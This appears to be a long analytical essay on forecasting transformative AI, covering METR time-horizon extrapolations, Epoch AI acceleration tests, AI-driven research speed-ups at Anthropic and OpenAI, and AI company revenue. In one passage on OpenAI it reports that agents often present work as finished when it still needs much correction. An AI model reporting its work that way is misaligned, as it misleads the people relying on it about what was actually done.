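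A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and the model may finish much sooner. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and everything needed to complete them, so the figure doesn't mean that the model can do half of what an employee does in two days. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a shorter account of the original study, said that models still couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance.

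The estimates also change when METR changes the tasks. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast episode with METR researcher David Rein, gives a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. On the newer set of tasks, the estimate for the same model is 5 hours 20 minutes.

### Has progress sped up?

Any forecast based on these measures has to assume a future rate of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether progress had recently sped up, using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of several maths benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

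Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure: a straight line, a pair of lines (one for reasoning models and one for all other models), a line with a single bend, and five curves that can steepen over time. One of those five is a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date.

A flexible curve nearly always fits past data well, so Epoch AI scored the curves on data it hadn't used to fit them. For METR's horizons, it started with models released up to January 2024, fitted all eight curves, and measured each one's error over the next six months. Then it added one more observation and repeated the process. It also checked whether leaving out a single model, or a tenth of the data, would change which curve scored best.

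Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across these three, the best fit used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models starting from a higher level and then improving two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. That test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setup developers haven't concentrated on in training. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI might have missed a change.

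These results are fairly good evidence that something changed in 2024. They are much weaker evidence about what happens next, because several of the steepening curves fit the data almost as well as the two lines. The data are not yet sufficient to tell whether a single change in training moved progress onto a faster but steady path or progress is still speeding up. The three positive results should count as little more than one finding, because they come from largely the same models and mostly cover programming and maths, where computers can check the answers.

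The release of Mythos that month led some people to suspect a further acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noted that the model was about on trend on the ECI but appeared to show six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own index. From that index he expected an 80% horizon of around six hours, and he called the result a key thing to watch. METR's figure was about half that, or one doubling short. Converting one measure of AI progress into another can evidently introduce an error of several months, even for a model that already exists.

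### Extrapolating to a month of work

The usual way to get a date from METR's data is to count the doublings that remain:

months = log₂(target length / current horizon) × doubling time in months

A full-time work month is 167 hours. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, reaching it takes 3.4 doublings. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024, while the longer record from 2019 gives about 207 days. Four months is a common compromise. It also roughly matches the ECI, because Naam reports that five ECI points have gone with one doubling of the 80% horizon, and at 14 points a year that makes one doubling every 4.3 months. (This is only a partial check, since the rule comes from many of the same models.)

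| Horizon in March 2026 | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Months needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (50% success) | 89 days | 3.4 | 10 | January 2027 |
| 16 hours (50% success) | 4 months | 3.4 | 13.5 | about May 2027 |
| 16 hours (50% success) | 207 days | 3.4 | 23 | February 2028 |
| 8.5 hours (low end of METR's interval) | 4 months | 4.3 | 17 | August 2027 |
| 55 hours (high end of METR's interval) | 4 months | 1.6 | 6.5 | September 2026 |
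| 3 hours 6 minutes (80% success) | 4 months | 5.8 | 23 | February 2028 |

The choice of doubling time changes the date most, by 13 months between the fastest and slowest rates. Uncertainty about Mythos's horizon changes it by about 11 months, and requiring 80% success instead of 50% changes it by nine and a half. These effects add up, so with the 80% horizon and a doubling time of 207 days, the date is June 2029.

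If the high end of METR's interval is correct, the date has already passed. METR's task suite couldn't have shown this, because its longest task took about 30 hours and METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

A constant doubling time is an assumption. Todd says many people expect horizons to double faster and faster, because a model that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to do the same over several months. One reader replied that this isn't true of people, since a junior developer who can build a major feature in a few weeks still can't direct a huge software project for a year, which takes different skills. If the reader is right, the next doublings could be harder than the last ones.

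Even if we knew when AI would be able to do month-long software tasks, we would not know when transformative AI would arrive. Doing such tasks is closer to what the automated coder would do, but still different, because a coding team also decides what to build, works with other people and keeps old systems running. These differences limit the likelihood ratio of this evidence for transformative AI, as in the earlier example about coding.

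### The case against the METR graph

Nathan Witkin, a research writer at New York University, wrote *Against the METR graph* for Transformer. When a reader asked how much to update forecasts because of the graph, he answered that "the proper update is zero", which amounts to giving it a likelihood ratio of 1.

The first argument for this view is that the benchmark has few long tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed every task that took people between two and four hours, but *How to game the METR plot* suggests that there were only six, mostly cybersecurity contests, a subject that developers handled cautiously because of the danger of misuse. If so, a model with a true success rate of 30% on such tasks would fail all six about 12% of the time. METR had also published descriptions of most of its tasks, so a company could raise its score by training on similar contests without improving its models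 at anything else.

The human times are uncertain too, because METR's averages leave out everyone who gave up, and the times for some of the longest tasks are only estimates. The tasks also come mainly from the field where AI companies have worked hardest to improve their models. On this view, the graph shows that models got better at what they were trained to do, which would happen even if transformative AI were far away.

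Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as those that take 30. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's horizons passed through the easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so some of the growth in those years was less impressive than it looks. A forecaster extrapolating from a 16-hour horizon should give more weight to growth since early 2025.

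METR accepts some of these criticisms. It said from the start that the link between horizons and real-world impact was unclear. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that the original tasks mostly took contractors eight hours or less, and that METR has to build more as models improve. More than doubling the number of long tasks has helped, but with 31 tasks, a measured 50% success rate still has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

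The trend is more robust than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) recalculated METR's results while allowing for failed attempts and uncertain human times. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon is too, and the growth rate stays the same. At one doubling every four months, a 2.3-fold error in the horizons would move the dates in the table by about five months.

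The doubling time itself could still be wrong if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, because the times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the others. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this and has asked METR for it.

Choices made in evaluating a single model can also matter. In June 2026, METR published three values for the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and warned that they were not robust. An extrapolation from any one of them would look far more precise than it was.

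I don't think these criticisms justify ignoring the graph completely. For that, Witkin would need to be certain that it would look the same whether or not transformative AI were near. Suppose a reader who trusts the graph thinks horizons had a 60% chance of growing this fast if transformative AI is coming by 2035, and a 30% chance if it isn't. That ratio of 2 would raise a 20% forecast to 33%. If Witkin is right, growth like this might be 45% likely in both cases. A reader who gives each view an even chance would average these estimates to get 52.5% and 37.5%, a ratio of 1.4, which would raise her forecast from 20% to 26%. I invented these numbers to illustrate that doubts about a measurement should usually shrink an update rather than eliminate it.

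### Newer measurements and real work

METR published an updated graph on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that METR expects to take people far longer than those in the original suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement.

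In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. But models have improved at evaluation design. METR rates newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and those from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on such tasks to stay hard to establish.

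Naam compares METR's graph with how agents perform inside AI companies. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allowed for ambiguous or impossible requests. Converting the models' ECI scores into METR horizons would give roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

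People expected some of this gap. METR times skilled programmers, but a specialist who already knows the project might be up to ten times faster. If a 16-hour METR task takes that specialist 1.6 hours, the horizon measured in the specialist's time is 3.3 doublings shorter. At four months per doubling, that is a delay of 13 months. But a tenfold difference in speed would explain only part of the 33-fold gap.

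OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) can also be used to estimate how fast performance on real work is improving. Between March and October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. We can fit a curve like METR's to the two success rates for each month, using the logarithmic midpoint of each range as the task length.

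| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

This calculation is rough, particularly for the 80% horizon, because both ranges are much longer than 16 minutes. But it may explain part of the disagreement. Naam bases his claim of slow progress on the 80% horizon, which seems to have hardly grown, while the 50% horizon has grown almost as fast as METR's. Which horizon matters depends on how easily someone can notice a failure and try again.

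The tasks also changed over those months. As the models improved, researchers may have given them harder work, which would hide some of the progress. METR avoids this by giving every model the same tasks. OpenAI's data has the advantage of coming from tasks that somebody needed done. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

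Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real office tasks from Epoch AI. None of them met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores. A high ECI score therefore isn't enough to show that a model could replace Epoch AI's staff, though a low one would be a good reason to doubt that it could.

Extrapolating from real work gives much later dates. Getting from 16 minutes to 167 hours at 80% success takes 9.3 doublings. Starting in October 2026, agents would reach 167 hours in about November 2029 if each doubling takes four months, or in about 2041 if each takes 19 months. The November 2029 date is some 21 months later than extrapolating from METR's 80% horizon gives. The choice of doubling time changes the date by more than 11 years, compared with 13 months in the earlier table, because many more doublings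 remain. Seven months of data from one company can't settle which rate is right, so a forecaster who relies on real work should have a much wider range of dates than one who relies on METR's graph.

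## How much AI speeds up AI research

Extrapolations of benchmark scores and task lengths usually assume that AI will keep improving at a steady pace. That assumption fails if AI systems do a growing share of AI research, because each improvement then speeds up the next. Research acceleration is how much faster AI capabilities improve because AI systems help with the research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated AI research makes as much progress in months as would take many years at the current rate.

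Research acceleration is especially important for forecasts of 2027 or 2028, because a large and growing acceleration would change the rate at which forecasters should extrapolate all the other trends. Another year of fast growth in computing power would only confirm a trend that most forecasts already include.

### When past rates stop being a guide

Suppose a milestone is ten years away at the old rate of progress, and research now runs at twice that rate. The milestone's arrival date depends heavily on how the rate changes from here.

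| Speed of research, starting at 2x | Time to make ten years' worth of progress |
|---|---|
| Stays at 2x | 5 years |
| Rises by another 1x after every two years' worth of progress | 2.9 years |
| Doubles after every two years' worth of progress | 1.9 years |

If the pattern in the last row continued, the following ten years' worth of progress would take about three weeks. Something would surely break the pattern before then, such as a shortage of chips or the time it takes to run an experiment. But a forecast that the milestone will arrive within two years doesn't depend on the pattern lasting long.

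Whether the loop can keep itself going depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Then:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^((1 − r)/r)

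Acceleration sustains itself only if r is greater than 1. If r is 1.2 and one doubling of efficiency takes six months, the next two take 5.3 and 4.8 months. If r is 0.7, they take 8.1 and 10.9 months, so progress slows even though AI is doing all the work.

Experiments also need chips, which makes the condition harder to meet. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If the compute for experiments stays fixed and only AI labour grows, r must exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8.

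In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a paper that models whether the feedback could be strong enough for AI research to take off by itself. The answer depends partly on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose total research effort has been doubling every year. If efficiency improved 1.57x a year, as in Patel and Han's experiment, r would be about 0.65. At 3x a year it would be 1.6, and at 10x a year, Anson Ho's guess, it would be 3.3. Only the last is above 1.8. Disagreement about this rate changed the dates in the compute forecast by a year or two, but here the rate could determine whether AI research takes off by itself.

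A loop that fails this test can still bring a milestone closer, because companies keep buying chips and hiring people. If AI doubles the pace of research for two years and the effect then fades, research is still two years ahead of where it would have been.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Until November 2026, most of the evidence on research acceleration came from companies' statements about themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came from outside researchers who worked with internal data from 12 August to 29 October. According to extracts Zvi quotes, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. The full report was about 100 pages long before Anthropic redacted it.

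The main public figure is based on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* describes this as about as much benchmark progress in one year as Anthropic had made between October 2023 and October 2025.

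METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 times is wider than the statistical interval because it also includes other sources of uncertainty. The conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR's team had some disagreements about it.

The evidence for a speed-up depends heavily on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. The public models alone are consistent with a single jump when Mythos arrived and progress at the old pace otherwise. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October. The documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model gave a speed-up of 1.7x, and including newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9x. A few points at the end of a short record can change its slope a lot, so the next few models will be a useful check on this estimate.

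The measured speedup also depends on the comparison period. METR warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a company's score rises by 10 points a year and later by 19, its progress has become 1.9 times as fast. But if the normal rate would have been 13 points a year, the later rate is only about 1.5 times normal.

METR also gives reasons it might have underestimated the change. Some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world effects. But the AECI, like other indexes, favours tasks that are easy to check, as Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

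### How much of the increase is due to AI

Faster progress doesn't by itself show that AI is improving AI. Anthropic could also have sped up by hiring better people, buying more chips or adopting ideas that its competitors already had.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025 but that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of the extra speed, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If progress is 1.9 times as fast and 80% of the extra 0.9 comes from AI, AI alone multiplies the pace by about 1.7. The AI Futures Project took the same figure from the report.

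Outsiders can't check how METR arrived at 80%, because Anthropic redacted the reasons. METR says much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

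*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%. METR ruled out training compute as an explanation, but that is different from the compute researchers use to test ideas. If AI gives a company many more ideas, the company has a strong reason to buy more compute to test them.

In Greenblatt's model, if AI multiplies research labour by some factor and the company increases its research compute by the same factor, labour contributes 55% of the speed-up and compute 45% (measured on a logarithmic scale). If METR's 80% covers both labour and compute, AI labour's part on that split is only 44%.

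Whether to attribute the speed-up from extra compute to AI is partly a question of definition, since the company might not have bought that compute if AI hadn't made it so useful. But the distinction affects forecasts. A speed-up from better AI could continue when chips run short. If nearly half of the total speed-up comes from giving researchers a growing share of the company's chips, that part ends when there are no more chips to reassign.

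### How much faster the researchers would have to be

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out in three steps what METR's result would mean for AI researchers. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

1. Overall progress comes from both training compute and better algorithms. If AI doubles overall progress without faster growth in training compute, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. To allow for uncertainty about AI's share, she uses 2 to 3 times.
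2. Algorithmic progress needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute hasn't grown faster, the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in algorithmic progress, which gives 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months, the increase might have to be about 10 times.

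Cotra compares a tenfold increase in this sense to researchers living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Giving every researcher nine assistants would speed up research less, because ten people usually can't do ten times as much useful research as one.

The table repeats her first two steps with different rates of algorithmic progress, assuming throughout that training compute grows fivefold a year. The last column shows the result if the company also doubles its experiment compute on top of its usual growth.

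| Earlier yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Algorithmic speed-up needed | Labour increase needed | Labour increase with twice the experiment compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3.5 times | 12 times | 6 times |
| 6x | 2.9 times | 8 times | 4 times |
| 10x | 2.7 times | 7 times | 4 times |

So Cotra's range is reasonable if METR's figures are right, but Tadepalli's objection could halve it. Step two also depends on how well labour can replace experiments. If researchers already have more good ideas than they can test, even a hundredfold increase in ideas won't help much.

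### The claim that AI makes staff twelve times as productive

Cotra notes that her estimate of about 10x is close to what Anthropic's employees report. In informal Slack polls and interviews, those using the company's most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive. This was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

METR called these answers very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and because making one person faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR had already criticized a staff survey for its sample size and for the level of detail and framing of its questions. It also cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

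Programmers have misjudged AI's effect on their own work before. In METR's first trial, with tools from early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI but thought afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the trial is weak evidence about productivity today, but people may still be bad at estimating how long a task would have taken without AI.

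The spread of AI tools has also made their effect on individual tasks harder to measure, as METR found in a second trial that began in August 2025. METR recruited ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, paid them $50 an hour, had them list tasks in advance, and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. A trial like this needs people who will do some of their work without AI, and those who gain most from AI have the strongest reason to refuse. If they stay away, the measured benefit will be too small.

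The match between the 10x and 12x estimates adds little evidence, because one comes from a simple model whose result could easily be half or twice as large, and the other comes from quick answers in a chat channel.

### Smaller numbers from OpenAI

Answers can depend heavily on how a question is asked. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their most advanced coding agents. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports the median answers as 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power.

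If a team that lost 40% of its people could do as well with agents as the full team would without them, the agents would make each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive. In Greenblatt's model, giving up 30% of computing power implies a factor of 1.3. Both factors are far below 12. The questions were hypothetical, the companies are different, and a team might refuse to lose more people for reasons other than productivity. But if AI let researchers each do twelve people's work, they should have been willing to give up much more to keep it.

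Another OpenAI survey suggests a somewhat larger benefit. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), 27 of 28 researchers would rather have the latest internal model than both a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. This implies that the agents are worth more to them than a colleague, but it doesn't show how much more.

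OpenAI's overall rate of progress has also risen much less than Anthropic's. OpenAI's models gained 16.4 points a year on its internal capabilities index, only 17% more than Epoch AI's figure of 14 for the industry. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different models and periods. OpenAI's figure is also an average over 15 months, which can hide a recent change. Progress at 14 points a year in the first half of that period and nearly 19 in the second would give the same average.

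Still, if AI were doubling the pace of research at all leading companies, a figure as low as OpenAI's would be somewhat surprising. Suppose that METR's result is four times as likely if AI is having this effect as if it isn't, and that OpenAI's result is half as likely. METR's result alone would then raise a 20% probability of such an effect to 50%, while the two results together would raise it from 20% to 33%.

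Activity at OpenAI has grown much faster than its score. In October the median researcher used agents for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. This usage would cost $2,400 a day at OpenAI's list prices, though it costs the company less. OpenAI warned in September that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with such figures, because research has many possible bottlenecks. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that agents often present work as finished when it still needs a lot of correction.

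OpenAI also asked its researchers who came up with the main ideas behind its models. Pre-training researchers credited people with all the central ideas in GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that the main idea was his but only worked well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

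This evidence helps distinguish an automated coder from a superhuman AI researcher. Agents that carry out people's ideas can save a lot of time, but they can't replace those people until they can also choose good research directions. One OpenAI researcher had no confidence that humans would keep their advantage in ideas for long. If models in the next few releases start producing a large share of the central ideas, that should change forecasts of when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive much more than another rise in agent spending would.

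### AI's share of the work

The share of code that AI writes is an even less reliable guide to research speed. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. If writing code used to take 40% of a researcher's time, and AI now does four-fifths of it instantly, each project would still take her 68% as long as before, so she would work about 1.5 times as fast. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, she would work only about 1.7 times as fast, because the other 60% of her work would take as long as before.

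Her real gain could be smaller, because someone has to review the code, or larger, because AI lets her try things she would never have had time to program. The share of code written by AI doesn't show which is true. It also can't rise past 100%, even if research keeps getting faster.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to cover research as a whole. In September 2026, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The index measures the relevant kind of work, but Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. A model that overestimated Claude's contribution could raise the index without any change in the research.

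Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Zvi presents this as a second way to reach METR's conclusion. The dates depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. If the index was 1% in February and 26% in August, a straight line through those points reaches 90% near the end of 2027, while an S-shaped curve reaches it around February 2027.

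Neither curve accounts for the remaining tasks possibly being harder. Companies are likely to give AI the easiest work first, so going from 26% to 50% may take more progress than going from 1% to 26%. If people still have to do the last 10% at their old speed, research can't go more than ten times as fast, however good AI is at the rest.

### Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration"

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety commitments, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company meets it when overall progress is, or looks likely to be, twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speedup.

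Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic filed a document saying that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks METR's report shows that it already has. METR is more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

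In its public August report, Anthropic said AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

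The difference between a speedup of 1.97 and 2 could trigger a safety commitment, but it should barely affect a forecast. The public wording matters more, because a reader could have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.3. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

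### Why forecasters moved their dates to 2027

METR's report had a particularly strong effect on the AI Futures Project because it contradicted an assumption in the group's December 2025 model. That model had put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model did, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. METR then found a large speed-up while people were still directing the work.

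Eli Lifland's median forecast for the superhuman AI researcher was about 2030 before the group moved its forecasts to 2027, according to a statement that Zvi quotes. Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo calculated that the acceleration METR attributes to AI is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo had expected slower progress but now thinks the intelligence explosion, extremely rapid AI progress driven by AI itself, will come in 2027 after all.

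A doubled pace of research can't explain such a large change by itself. Mid-2030 was a little over three and a half years away, and doing the same work twice as fast would take until about September 2028. For the median to fall in 2027, research would have to keep getting faster, or the milestone would have to be closer than Lifland had thought.

If he had previously given the superhuman AI researcher a 20% chance by the end of 2027, raising that to 50% would take new evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 4. Suppose a large AI-driven speed-up by now was 90% likely if the milestone was coming by the end of 2027 and 25% likely if it wasn't. Even perfect proof of the speed-up would then have a ratio of only 3.6. If METR's report is as reliable as in the earlier example (70% against 10%), its ratio would be about 2.6, enough to raise 20% to 39%. The other evidence the group cites would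 have to account for a fair amount of the revision.

Cotra extrapolates that the recent acceleration, if it continued, would produce superintelligence within a year. She calls this extrapolation naive, and it depends on the acceleration compounding, as AI speeds up researchers who then build better AI. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in that conclusion. AI could permanently double the speed of research without ever making it ten times as fast if researchers run out of useful ideas or of compute for experiments.

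Cotra's article is also not independent of the AI Futures Project's update. It relies on the same report, and she thanks Greenblatt for help with the modelling and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments.

Some well-informed people did not expect this speed-up, though Zvi complains that people should have seen it coming. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR thought a large acceleration would be surprising. Both had reason to expect less, because new ideas get harder to find and progress had depended heavily on growing compute. Anthropic's public statement in August also made the speed-up look smaller than its private figures did.

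That excuse weakens after the Opus 5.5 estimate in September. People who already believed that estimate and the later 1.7x figure learned from METR mainly that outside researchers agreed with the company and thought AI was the main cause. METR's findings were much more informative for people who had dismissed both figures as marketing.

Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, though without a deliberate slowdown he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a serious possibility. He can accept METR's measurements and still hold his lower probability, because small changes in an accelerating trend can greatly shift the later dates projected from it.

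METR's report is weaker evidence about whether transformative AI will arrive by 2035, because that requires more than faster AI research. Suppose the chance of a large speed-up by now was 50% if transformative AI will arrive by 2035 and 20% if it won't. If the report is as reliable as in the last example, its likelihood ratio is about 1.8, which raises a 20% forecast to 31%. A reader who had already taken Anthropic's published figures into account might put those chances at 80% and 60% instead. The likelihood ratio would then be about 1.3, and if her forecast was 20% after counting those figures, the report would raise it to only 24%.

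## Revenue, adoption, productivity and jobs

Faster research inside AI companies counts as transformative AI only once it changes the rest of the economy. Economic figures are the most direct evidence of whether that is happening, and they are currently mixed. AI companies' revenue has grown at a rate very few businesses ever reach, but AI's effects on output and employment are small or disputed.

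### What should move first

Companies have to pay for AI before they can use it, so AI companies' revenue should grow well before transformative AI arrives. The share of firms using AI and the output of individual workers should also rise early. Hiring might change early too, because an employer can leave a vacancy unfilled without dismissing anyone.

Growth in national productivity, meaning output per hour worked, should speed up at about the same time as transformative AI arrives, since faster growth would be part of a change as large as the industrial revolution. Official confirmation would come later, because statisticians need months to collect the figures and often revise them.

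Weak productivity growth is therefore very little evidence about a milestone that a company could reach inside its own data centres. It is stronger evidence about a milestone defined by economic effect, especially one that is supposed to be close. The chances in this table are invented, and each forecast starts at 20% to make comparison easier.

| Claim | Chance of weak productivity growth in 2026 if true | If false | Likelihood ratio | New forecast |
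|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028 | 92% | 95% | 0.97 | 19.5% |
| Transformative AI by 2035 | 85% | 95% | 0.89 | 18.3% |
| Transformative AI by the end of 2028 | 40% | 95% | 0.42 | 9.5% |

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

OpenAI had annualized revenue of $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to people familiar with its finances quoted in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. That was about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $71 billion at the end of September to $81 billion a month later, according to figures it published while preparing to sell shares to the public, reported in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. The two companies' combined annualized revenue was therefore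 roughly $131 billion, although their latest figures are from a month apart.

Both figures are run rates, which scale recent revenue up to a full year. Willison (2026) quotes a journalist's description of Anthropic's formula, which came from an unnamed source. The company multiplies the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by usage by 13, then adds 12 times one month of subscription revenue. A customer that spends $1 million on a single project in those 28 days therefore adds $13 million to the run rate, even if it never buys anything again.

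OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue run rates look believable when checked against booked revenue. In the third quarter OpenAI took in $10 billion and Anthropic about $17 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. Multiplying by four gives $40 billion and $68 billion a year, somewhat below the run rates of about $50 billion and $71 billion at the end of that quarter. Both companies were growing by nearly half each quarter, so revenue in September should have been above the quarter's monthly average, which would explain why the run rates are higher.

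Reported revenue figures can still differ widely. In late September, Mills reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion, but the company's finance chief later said it was close to $50 billion at the end of that month. The sources may have used different definitions.

The companies also count sales differently, as *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) explains. Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of its sales through partners. If a customer paid $100 through a partner that kept $20, Anthropic would record $100 and OpenAI might record $80. The $131 billion total is therefore rough.

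Some of the revenue also comes from within the AI industry. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, these customers probably include other AI developers training their own models on Claude's answers. Spending by those developers shows that Claude is useful for making AI models, but not that it is useful elsewhere, such as in a hospital.

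### From $131 billion to 1% of world output

World output was $118 trillion last year, according to a World Bank figure that Mint cites, so 1% of it is $1.18 trillion. That is nine times the two companies' combined run rate. The time needed to get there depends on the growth rate:

years = log(9) / log(yearly growth)

| Yearly growth | Where the rate comes from | Time to reach $1.18 trillion |
|---|---|---|
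| 10x | Slightly below Anthropic's growth in 2025 | 11 months |
| 4.7x | Anthropic's third-quarter growth, repeated for a year | 17 months |
| 3x | OpenAI's third quarter compared with a year earlier | 2 years |
| 2.6x | Goldman Sachs' projection for Anthropic, 2026 to 2027 | 2 years 3 months |
| 1.8x | Goldman Sachs' projection for Anthropic, 2027 to 2029 | 3 years 9 months |

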